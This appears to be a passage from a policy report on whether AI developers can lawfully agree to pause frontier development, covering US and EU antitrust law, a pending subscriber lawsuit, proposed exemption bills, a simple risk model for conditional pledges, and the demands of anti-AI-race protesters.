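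The moratorium also involved three governments that owned their weapons programmes and earned nothing from testing, whereas AI companies need new models to attract customers. A paused AI developer can also use its existing models to design better ones, which a nuclear laboratory could not do with its bombs.

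## May competitors lawfully agree to stop?

AI developers are competing businesses, so in the United States an agreement between them to slow down may be illegal, even if they all sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe. The governments that suspended nuclear tests in 1958 were free to act together.

The main obstacle is section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 antitrust law that prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Taken literally, the section would outlaw many ordinary business contracts, so the Supreme Court applies it only to unreasonable restraints. Customers who lose money through a violation can sue for three times their loss, and the Justice Department can prosecute the clearest cases as crimes.

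An agreement needs at least two parties, but it doesn't have to be written. Suppose one developer, Alder, pauses, and another, Birch, sees this and pauses for its own reasons. They have acted alike without agreeing. But if Alder's chief executive had first asked whether Birch would follow, and Birch's chief executive had said yes, a court could find an agreement.

The court would then use one of two tests. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal per se. They condemn these without examining their effects, because such agreements almost always harm customers. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps.

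The choice of legal test often decides the case. If Alder and Birch run a joint laboratory that evaluates models, and agree to keep its most dangerous findings secret, the secrecy supports a real joint project and a court would probably weigh its effects. If they agree only to train nothing larger than their current models for a year, the limit supports no joint project. Holland & Knight warn that a safety justification is unlikely to save this second kind of agreement.

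### Why a safety motive may not help

A customer who dislikes one developer's slowdown can switch to a faster rival, but not if all the developers slow down together, whatever their motive. The developers' motive is also hard to verify, because a joint slowdown saves each company money and protects the leader's position.

In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to weigh this argument, because Congress had already chosen competition and a group of competitors could not overrule that choice.

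One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision arguably bars courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. If so, even the rule of reason would do little to help Alder and Birch. Proof that their pause cut the risk of catastrophe from 6.9 per cent to zero would not count in their favour.

A good political cause doesn't help much either. In 1990 the Court ruled against a boycott by Washington lawyers who refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. Competitors may lobby together for a law, so Alder and Birch could jointly ask Congress to impose a pause. But they probably couldn't agree to stop work to pressure Congress.

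### Four ways to pause

| Arrangement | Is there an agreement? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| One developer pauses alone | No | Very low |
| Executives say publicly that each would stop if the others did | Perhaps, depending on what else they said and did | Uncertain |
| Developers sign a contract to stop | Yes | Highest |
| A shared auditor's finding stops everyone | Probably | High |

Public statements are the hardest to judge because a chief executive who says "we would stop if Birch did" may be expressing an opinion or making Birch an offer. Section 1 applies only if somebody accepts the offer, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use a different law against an offer that nobody accepted.

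A signed contract proves that an agreement exists, but whether the agreement is lawful still depends on its details. A short pause after a specific model fails a specific test is more likely to survive a legal challenge than an open-ended limit on training, especially if the pause is part of a joint investigation.

Alaga and Schuett suggested in 2023 that using a third party, such as an auditor, could avoid some antitrust concerns. Recent cases about hotel prices make that suggestion less reassuring. Casino hotels in Atlantic City allegedly gave a software company private data on prices and occupancy, and largely followed the room rates it recommended. In July 2026 an appeals court revived a lawsuit against them, partly because each hotel allegedly knew that its competitors were also supplying data, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). A different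 appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels the year before. Both decisions depended on whether the software pooled competitors' private information, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026).

An auditor that collected confidential test results from five developers and then told all five to stop would be much like the Atlantic City software, except that the developers would have to follow the auditor's instructions. A court might apply the rule of reason because of the safety purpose. Publishing the finding and letting each developer decide what to do would be legally safer, but Birch could then keep training.

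Lawyers disagree about how much coordination antitrust law allows. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more collective safety work than the debate suggests. Much depends on what counts as safety work. Sharing a newly discovered way to bypass a model's safeguards is fairly easy to defend, but agreeing on how fast to train the next model is much harder to defend.

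### Does anyone need a waiver?

Amodei expected this problem and wrote in his September essay that the US government should mediate discussions between the companies "or at least enable" them. The government would not have to take part, but it would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

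Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI welcomed federal safety requirements but did not "need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to start giving the public confidence in its safety (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

Altman's and Amodei's positions are closer than they sound. OpenAI can admit evaluators and publish test results without agreeing on anything with a rival, so Altman is right that it can begin this work now. Amodei wanted protection for talks between companies. If those talks led to a joint limit on training, OpenAI would need protection as much as Anthropic would.

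Some AI companies apparently wanted more than a narrow waiver. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that they had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four paying subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual subscription to one of these services since 12 September, according to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026).

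In *Buist v. Anthropic*, the subscribers allege that the companies agreed to limit how fast they improve their products, so that customers get less for their money. They accept that AI may be dangerous but argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News. They want triple damages and a court order banning joint limits on development speed, computing power, training or release dates.

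The subscribers' evidence is almost entirely public. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The subscribers treat Amodei's essay as an offer, and the supportive replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance. They also point to the employees' July letter and argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk.

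The replies are weak evidence because they expressed wishes about slowing down rather than promises. The July letter is weaker still because it came from employees. But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The day before the essay, Altman had also told Fortune that he expected the companies' leaders to meet and agree on a plan (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). These remarks suggest that the companies were in contact, though perhaps only about lawful safety measures.

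The subscribers must also show that they lost something. Legal 500 reports that, in a separate case, a federal judge recently dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed. Google's release of four Gemini 4 models that autumn will make a slowdown harder to prove.

If the subscribers won, the damages might be modest. Suppose 10 million people paid $20 a month, and an unlawful slowdown made the service 5 per cent less valuable for six months. Their loss would be $60 million, or $180 million after tripling. Companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could afford that, but a court order against joint limits would end the pause.

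No court has found that the companies made such an agreement. Legal 500 described the case on 8 November as a proposed class action and reported no ruling.

### An exemption from Congress

Congress could make joint pauses lawful. On 23 July, two months before the lawsuit, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would allow competitors to agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI to reduce specified security risks. These include biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates such dangers.

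Before starting, the companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need its approval, so Alder and Birch could stop the day they gave notice. That speed would suit a scheme in which one failed test requires several developers to stop.

But to use this protection in a lawsuit, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their action served other purposes. An email from Alder's finance director about the money a pause would save could make the second point harder to prove.

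The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a pause that was reasonably likely to increase the overall security risk. The bill's list of risks includes AI development by hostile states, such as China, when it poses a threat, so the attorney general could argue that a long American pause would help Chinese developers catch up. A court might then end the pause even if the companies had acted in good faith.

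In June, Representative Bob Latta proposed adding a similar exemption to the annual defence bill. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), companies would lose their protection if the attorney general or the FTC determined that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. This would leave them more exposed if officials in Washington changed their minds.

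Senators at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill, according to Semafor's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). The Schiff–Banks bill, S. 5105, went to the Senate Judiciary Committee (wtfvote.us, *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws*, 2026), and the House version, *H.R. 9914* (2026), went to the House Judiciary Committee. Congress does not appear to have passed either. Google supports the legislation, but in its statement, released by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), it praises sharing threat information and working on common standards, and doesn't mention joint delays.

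### Guidance from the agencies

Antitrust officials have been sceptical about an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, said in September that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that two former officials, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also see no need for one. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

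Kanter argues that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make their own products safe. Alder can indeed add safeguards on its own, but that doesn't resolve its worry that Birch will build the dangerous model anyway.

Most contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a plan, and it answers in a business review letter. Stanley Woodward, who was running the department's Antitrust Division, said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". In September the department was reportedly considering new guidance, but it does not appear to have issued any.

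These letters often take months, which Just Security considers too slow when collaboration is urgent. Developers could avoid this problem by asking about a whole pausing scheme before any model failed a test. But the letters don't prevent private lawsuits like the subscribers', although a judge might find the department's reasoning persuasive.

The two agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity is a possible model. It reassured companies that they could usually share technical information about threats, but did not cover agreements about how fast to develop products. An older law on joint research also offers some protection, which Holland & Knight describes as only partial.

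### A government order

If developers stop because a law or court orders each of them to, they are not agreeing with one another, so the order can avoid the antitrust problem. It also binds companies that would never have signed a pact.

Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to block a model's release or use, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

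This would not produce a joint pause, because the judge would halt one model at a time. It also appears weaker than the outline Amodei published later in November, which would let a regulator block training as well. Congress would have to write a broader law to stop every frontier developer at once.

### Europe

An American exemption would not protect developers from EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and expressly mentions those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. The Commission can also act against looser coordination or exchanges of information without finding a formal agreement, as Mayer Brown point out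 in connection with pricing software. Companies can defend an agreement if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. A brief pause to fix a shared danger might qualify, but developers would have trouble showing that a long halt to research promoted technical progress.

### Does the law excuse a developer that keeps going?

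Antitrust law makes it hardest to use the rival-conditional pledges that would work best. If Alder says it would stop if Birch did, its legal risk is fairly small, but both companies can keep racing. If they sign an agreement to stop on 1 March, with penalties and an auditor, both are committed to stopping, but a plaintiff could use the agreement as strong evidence against them. Until Congress or the agencies act, a cautious lawyer would probably advise them not to sign.

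The law also makes it harder for a developer to learn whether rivals have met the condition in its pledge. Companies can share technical safety evidence, as Karnofsky hopes they might do privately, with relatively little legal risk, but according to Mondaq, discussing capabilities, release dates and training spending comes closer to the legal limit. An independent evaluator that publishes its findings would be a legally safer source.

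None of this prevents Alder from stopping alone. The subscribers suing the four developers say they don't object to a company slowing down independently for safety reasons, and the court order they want would still allow it. Alder may fear losing customers or a dispute with its shareholders, but antitrust law does not require it to train a model it thinks carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. It could also promise publicly to stop at a fixed risk limit whatever Birch does. Because Birch would not have to promise anything in return, this would be much safer legally than a promise to stop together.

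## How reliable must a pledge be to keep risk under a fixed limit?

A lawful promise to stop at a fixed risk limit can still fail, because the developer may miss the danger, break its word, or stop while others carry on. A simple model shows how much each failure matters. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk.

Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if development goes on, *s* the chance that the pledge stops dangerous development everywhere in time, and *q* the risk that remains after work restarts. The total risk is then *r*(1 − *s*) + *qs*.

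The chance *s* is the product of three probabilities: that somebody detects the danger, that the developer then keeps its word, and that all other capable developers then stop too. Each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. The third is therefore the chance that rivals stop once a danger has been detected and one company has already stopped because of it, which may well be higher than the chance that they would stop if neither had happened.

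If the risk is 10 per cent when the pledge fails, and the chances of meeting its three conditions are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the pledge works with probability 0.36 (their product) and fails with probability 0.64. The total risk is then 10 × 0.64, or 6.4 per cent, even if restarting carries no risk. If the risk after restart is 2 per cent, the total is 7.1 per cent.

Better tests would reduce the risk only slightly. Perfect detection would raise *s* to 0.40 and cut the risk from 6.4 per cent to 6 per cent. If the other developers were instead certain to stop, *s* would be 0.72 and the risk 2.8 per cent.

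If the limit is 0.1 per cent, which Alder exceeded in the first example, and *q* is zero, *s* must be at least 99 per cent. If the three chances are equal, each must be about 99.7 per cent. A test that sensitive would probably also stop many safe models. Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise, so a 0.8 chance of a developer keeping its word may already be too high.

How reliable a pledge must be also depends on how dangerous development is. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent and a forecasting group's figure of 25 per cent for an AI takeover by 2100. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses 75 per cent in a worked example of development at full speed. These figures don't all measure the same thing, but they show the range.

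| Risk if development goes on | *s* needed for a 1% limit | *s* needed for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 98% |
| 10% | 90% | 99% |
| 25% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 75% | 98.7% | 99.9% |

### The restart condition must meet the limit too

The table assumes that restarting is perfectly safe. If *q* is 2 per cent, even a pledge that never fails leaves a risk of 2 per cent, twenty times the 0.1 per cent limit. If *q* is 0.05 per cent, a pledge can meet the limit, but *s* must rise to 99.5 per cent.

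A developer that accepts a risk limit needs a restart condition at least as strict as the limit. Anthropic's condition for ending a delay is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The condition includes no figure, so nobody can tell whether meeting it would keep risk below 0.1 per cent or only below 5 per cent.

Evidence for such a low figure would be hard to get. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. These tests usually can't distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. If the tests are independent, a system with a 10 per cent risk passes ten in a row about 35 per cent of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk was below 0.1 per cent, a developer would need about 3,000 passes without a failure. Real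 tests might reveal more than a pass or a fail, but a developer would probably also have to understand why its model was safe.

A limit on monthly risk can look stricter than it is. The AI Futures Project suggests that a regulator might cap each company's existential risk at 1 per cent per month, as judged by outside assessors. It calls this cap "enormously high" and compares it with US aviation rules, which allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Spread evenly over the month, 1 per cent is nearly 14,000 times that rate. Three companies that stayed at the cap for 30 months would run a combined risk of about 60 per cent. To keep their total under 0.1 per cent over the same period, each would have to stay near 0.001 per cent a month.

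Nor would the cap be an absolute bar, because the AI Futures Project would consider relaxing it if China sped up.

### How much safety does a pause buy?

The simple model takes *q* as given, but *q* depends on what developers do with the time. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a developer that divides its computing power between serving customers, research into stronger AI models and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later AI model less dangerous. In this scenario, AI goes from fully automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe.

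A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power moved to safety research, cuts the risk by four-fifths, to 15 per cent. The risk still exceeds the limit in Gan's scenario, which is about 1.6 per cent per company per month. A pause of this kind would have to last 17.2 months to meet that limit, but a rival would catch up after 12.

A companion paper adds a second country that starts six months behind and does less safety research. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives these results:

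| Pause | Risk of catastrophe from either country |
|---|---|
| None; both race | 80% |
| Leader alone, 12 months | 29% |
| Both, 12 months | 27% |
| Both, 24 months | 7% |
| Both, 36 months | 2.3% |
| Both, 48 months | 1.5% |

None of these pauses brings the risk near the 0.1 per cent limit, and on Gan's parameters a longer one wouldn't either. When the pause begins, the leader's existing AI carries a risk of about 0.24 per cent a month. Safety research cuts that risk by roughly 17 per cent each month, so the total over a very long pause is about 1.3 per cent. The simple model leaves out this risk during the pause. To meet the limit, the pledge would have to take effect before any model was that dangerous.

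These papers explain the mechanism better than the simple formula does, but their numbers are not independent evidence. Gan fits the 75 per cent risk and the value of safety research to the AI Futures Project's judgements, and calls the results a scenario. The results also depend on the assumption that the danger ends when the first country reaches the final stage. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower also reaches that stage, the 24-month joint pause leaves a risk of 79 per cent instead of 7 per cent.

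Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a system is ready, when researchers can study the system itself, and then to slow down. He therefore thinks a pause of months or a few years would often capture most of the benefit. But he is looking for the launch time that is best for people alive today, 170,000 of whom die every day. In his simplest calculation, superintelligence would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400 if it went well, so launching at once is worth it at any risk of annihilation below 97 per cent. Someone who accepts this reasoning could restart development at a risk hundreds of times higher than 0.1 per cent.

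### Longer pauses are harder to keep

More time for safety research lowers *q*, but it may also lower *s*. Developers' computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that secretly resumes work can advance faster the later it starts. In Gan's scenario, a follower that resumes work at the start of the pause needs 12 months to overtake a paused leader, but one that resumes two years later needs less than six. As the pause continues, the leader needs more monitoring to catch a breach in time.

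With invented values for what each country stands to gain from the planned 36-month pause in the table, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months, so the pause could break down then. The agreement could last 25 months if the two countries also committed to the same safety research, and halving the cost of monitoring could extend it to the full 36.

Even an agreement that both countries want to keep may be far from 99 per cent reliable. At the start of the pause, the cheapest effective monitoring in Gan's model would catch only 32 per cent of secret advances in time. That would deter a government that weighs the gains and losses as the model assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would probably succeed. By the same formula, catching 99 per cent of breaches would take 12 times as much monitoring, about seven times the most that either country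 would pay for.

### Partial slowdowns and repeated pauses

The simple model is too strict because it counts anything short of a complete stop as a failure. Suppose that in half of the cases where the pledge fails to stop everyone, it still slows development enough to cut the risk from 10 per cent to 6. With *q* at 2 per cent, the total risk then falls from 7.1 to 5.8 per cent, but the risk in the cases where development slows is still 60 times the limit.

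The effect of a slowdown also depends on its timing. Gan finds that in one scenario, global risk falls from 80 to 41 per cent if the leading country limits capability research to 5 per cent of its computing power and gives 25 per cent to safety, while the follower races. But if the leader alone observes a monthly risk ceiling, global risk rises to 97 per cent, even though the risk from its own AI, considered separately, falls from 75 to 65 per cent. The ceiling slows the leader mainly near the end of the race, when AI is very powerful and the follower can catch up with fewer safeguards.

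Developers may also have to stop more than once. If development passes through three dangerous stages, each with the 7.1 per cent risk calculated above, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 20 per cent. To keep the total under 0.1 per cent, the risk at each stage would have to stay near 0.03 per cent. Repeated testing within a stage would help only slightly. If two independent tests raised the chance of detection from 0.9 to 0.99, *s* would rise from 0.36 to about 0.40.

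### What if a careless rival takes the lead?

A pledge can also increase risk when only one developer keeps it. With the probabilities used above, a developer that has promised to stop whatever others do stops alone 36 per cent of the time. In another 28 per cent of cases nobody stops, and in the remaining 36 per cent everybody does. If a lone stop lets a less careful rival take the lead and raises the risk from 10 to 15 per cent, the total risk across the three cases is 8.9 per cent. If it raises the risk above 18 per cent, the total is higher than it would be without the pledge.

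This is Anthropic's argument against stopping alone, and whether it holds depends on how much the rival relies on the leader. In Gan's main scenario, the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so it slows when the leader stops, which is why a lone 12-month pause lowers the risk so much. A follower that matched the leader's computing power and didn't need to copy its ideas would catch up in 4.4 months. Leading US companies are probably closer to this second case, since they have a lot of computing power and are often only a few months apart.

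A rival-conditional pledge avoids this danger, but it leaves the original 10 per cent risk in place whenever the rivals refuse.

### Is a pledge that misses the limit still worth making?

The strongest reply to these calculations is that cutting risk from 10 per cent to 7.1 per cent is an enormous benefit. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the pledge would save about 230 million lives on average. Rejecting the pledge because it misses the limit would give up that benefit for nothing, unless the rejection led to something better. The reply is especially persuasive when no available policy would meet the limit.

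This is a good reason to make the pledge, and a supporter of an absolute bar can accept it. But it compares the risk with and without the pledge, while a risk limit applies to the risk that remains. Similarly, a factory that cuts its emissions by 29 per cent may still emit seventy times the legal limit.

Alder's pledge would miss the limit even if the limit covered only the risk from Alder's own model. A defender could argue for this narrower limit because no single developer can be responsible for the whole world's risk, and Birch's refusal to stop would then no longer count against Alder. But if the model carries a 2 per cent risk, and Alder has a 0.9 chance of detecting the danger and a 0.8 chance of keeping its word, the pledge would leave a risk of 0.56 per cent even if restarting were perfectly safe. This is much closer to the 0.1 per cent limit but still more than five times as high.

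Alder could do better by applying its restart condition before it starts training. It would wait until it had good evidence that the risk was below 0.1 per cent, rather than train the model until somebody detected a danger. This would make Alder less likely to go ahead despite a danger that the tests had missed, because passing the tests would not be enough to start training. Alder would still have to keep its word, and it might have to wait a very long time.

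## Would a pledge satisfy critics who say no company should build such systems?

Under a conduct rule against building superintelligence, even good evidence of safety would not permit Alder to go ahead. A rival-conditional pledge can't satisfy such a rule either, for the following reasons:

1. The rule forbids Alder to build superintelligence, whatever its competitors do.
2. Alder's pledge requires it to stop only if its competitors stop.
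3. If Birch carries on, Alder can build superintelligence and still keep its pledge.
4. Building it would break the rule.
5. So neither making the pledge nor keeping it is enough to satisfy the rule.

Ordinary laws work the same way. A company that promises to stop bribing officials once its competitors stop is still breaking the law against bribery in the meantime, even if its promise is sincere and may help to end bribery in the industry.

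A developer can reject this conclusion only by disputing the rule. But the conclusion is narrow, because the pledge doesn't oblige Alder to build anything, and Alder could promise more: "We will not build superintelligence. We will also stop all other frontier training if Birch does." Keeping the first promise would satisfy the rule, and the second would add a conditional pause.

If the rule forbids only building superintelligence, Alder can train its next model without breaking it. Some critics want a broader rule against any frontier training, which Alder is already breaking. They argue that each larger model is a step towards superintelligence and nobody knows how many steps remain.

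A capability-triggered pledge fails the conduct rule because it lets Alder resume once its safeguards are adequate, and Alder may then build superintelligence. The pledge would satisfy the rule only if the trigger came before superintelligence and the pause never ended. Even then, supporters of the broader rule would object that Alder has to train a dangerous model to find out that it is dangerous.

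A government-conditional pledge lets Alder continue until governments act. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on 19 November (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026), so a promise to stop under an international agreement requires nothing of an American developer for now. If governments banned superintelligence and Alder obeyed, it would comply with the conduct rule in practice. A critic could welcome that and still think Alder was wrong to have been willing to build superintelligence before the ban.

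### What the critics ask for

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with methods like today's will kill everyone on Earth, no matter who builds it. Yudkowsky made the same prediction in TIME in March 2023, when he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs.

The critics' rule rests on the prediction that a careful developer's superintelligence would be as deadly as a careless one's. If that is right, Alder achieves nothing by building it before Birch does. The critics could therefore relax the rule if somebody found a very different method and understood it well.

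The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* has a wider following. More than 1,000 experts and public figures signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. They want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The ban could therefore end, like a pause, but it applies whatever a developer's rivals do. No developer could lift it by publishing its own safety case, because scientists and the public would both have to agree.

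PauseAI and Stop AI are protest groups with different aims. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023, and Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner founded Stop AI in 2024, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Stop AI is known for civil disobedience, such as blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development* reports that it wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Some supporters of a permanent ban argue that no experiment could show that a system smarter than all of humanity would stay safe forever.

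PauseAI wants a temporary halt, and one of its flyers asks governments to enforce it worldwide. The campaign group ControlAI also wants countries to coordinate so that superintelligence is not created "by anyone, anywhere".

| Critics | What they would forbid | When it could be allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligence built with methods like today's | When people have very different methods and understand them |
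| Signatories of the 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| PauseAI | The race to superintelligence | When developers can proceed safely |
| Stop AI | Creating superintelligence | Never |

None of these critics accepts rivals' efforts to build superintelligence as a justification for a developer to build it too. But they disagree about whether a developer deserves any credit for seeking a halt while it continues frontier work.

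A chief executive's promise about what the company would do if others stopped is unlikely to satisfy someone who thinks working there is wrong. At a march in September 2026, protesters called on employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs and push for internationally agreed limits, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026).

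Others see such a promise as common ground. *You should come to The AI Protest*, a post written before a march in July 2026, tells employees of frontier developers that by marching they would support a goal their companies share. The companies had "gestured at this in principle" but "stopped short of committing", and the march was meant to get them to commit.

A critic can also accept the conduct rule and still want the pledge. Soares believes that nobody should build superintelligence with current methods, but he spoke at a march whose organisers asked developers for a conditional promise. These positions are consistent because a promise may make a halt more likely even if it doesn't make Alder's work acceptable.

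Critics who credit a developer for seeking a halt would find Anthropic's record mixed. After the company called in June for the option of a worldwide pause, its research institute planned to bring together officials, scientists, campaigners and competitors to discuss how one might work, according to a summary from Fudan University. That is a real effort to make a halt possible. But Amodei wrote in November that pausing was undesirable as well as infeasible, which makes it harder to believe that his company is seeking a halt.

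### The protesters who demanded a conditional pledge

On 1 September 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. According to the San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI, to use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and to have Amodei explain why he believes he has the right to risk human lives. He attached no condition about competitors. Almost two weeks later, the company had not publicly responded.

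Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices on 5 September and asked for much less. In his statement, reproduced in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, he asks Hassabis to promise publicly that the company will stop developing frontier models if all its major competitors agree to stop too. An open letter that Waite (2025) quotes in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’* specifies companies "in the West and China". Trazzi told Waite he had looked for something that would make the world better and that Hassabis might agree to within weeks.

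Trazzi's text asks for a halt to development, but The Hans India described his demand as a promise not to release new models. A company could keep that promise while training ever more powerful models for internal use.

Trazzi stopped within a week, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. He believed a close colleague had passed his letter to Hassabis. *Stop AI Race* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that when a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis about a collective pause in January 2026, he answered "I think so". This is the closest any of the companies came to granting the demand, but it was not a promise. There is no evidence that the hunger strike influenced his answer.

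Trazzi then founded a movement, Stop the AI Race, and took the demand to other companies. On 21 March 2026, nearly 200 people marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. When he announced the march, Trazzi pointed out that Anthropic had just removed the commitment to pause from its RSP (*Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, 2026). The protesters were asking Anthropic for less than it had promised until February, since the old commitment did not depend on its rivals stopping first.

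On its event page for the march, Stop The AI Race (2026) treats Hassabis's answer as openness to a conditional pause. It also quotes Amodei as saying at Davos that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. But other developers are also in the race, so even taken as a promise, his remark required nothing of Anthropic.

Between 200 and 400 people, depending on the report, joined the next march on 11 July. The movement made a single demand on its website, that the head of each major AI company publicly promise to pause work on frontier models if all the others credibly pause too. Financial Express reported that the companies had not directly responded. Trazzi argues that chief executives who say what they "expect" to do have not committed to doing it.

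Under the proposed pause, people could keep using existing AI systems, but developers would stop training more capable ones. Researchers would move to narrower applications and safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. By then the movement also wanted an international agreement that covered China.

The table shows how the demands changed.

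| Date | Protest | Who was asked | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Reichstadter's hunger strike | Anthropic | Stop, and work to halt the global race |
| September 2025 | Trazzi's hunger strike | Google DeepMind | Promise to halt if the other major companies agree to |
| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Promise to pause if every other major lab does |
| July 2026 | Stop the AI Race | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Promise to pause if every other major lab does |
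| September 2026 | Stop the AI Race | San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors | Declare an emergency and enforce a pause |
| November 2026 | Stop the AI Race | Trump and Xi | Negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence |

### Did they think a pledge would be enough?

The protesters treated the pledge as a first step. Waite reports that Trazzi wanted it to lead to a coordinated halt, ideally under an international agreement. In February 2026, more than 300 people marched through London to ask chief executives to support a pause publicly. PauseAI (2026) called such support "the first step towards binding international regulation".

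Trazzi said in 2025 that if enough company leaders made these statements, the result would be "global coordination around a pause". In March he added that once everyone had agreed, "we can enforce this", according to exchange4media's *Stop the AI Race* (2026). This is plausible up to a point, because a company is more willing to stop if it believes that its rivals will too. But executives risk little by making such statements if they expect at least one competitor to refuse, and Trazzi doesn't explain who would enforce the pause.

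Under the later wording, every lab could also make the promise and keep racing, since each would be waiting for the others to stop. Trazzi's original wording comes closer to avoiding this, because Google DeepMind would have to halt once the others agreed to halt, even if they had not yet done so. A commenter on the July post suggests a clearer version, in which each company promises to stop once every major lab has made the same promise, so the pause would start when the last lab signed. If the protesters renew their demand to companies, they should ask for this version.

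A precise, achievable demand also attracts people who would not join a general protest against AI. Sloan, who marched in July, says he came because the movement had an actual objective that "could conceivably be met". Even a refusal from an executive would be useful, because someone who would not pause if everyone else did could no longer say that competition was the only reason for continuing.

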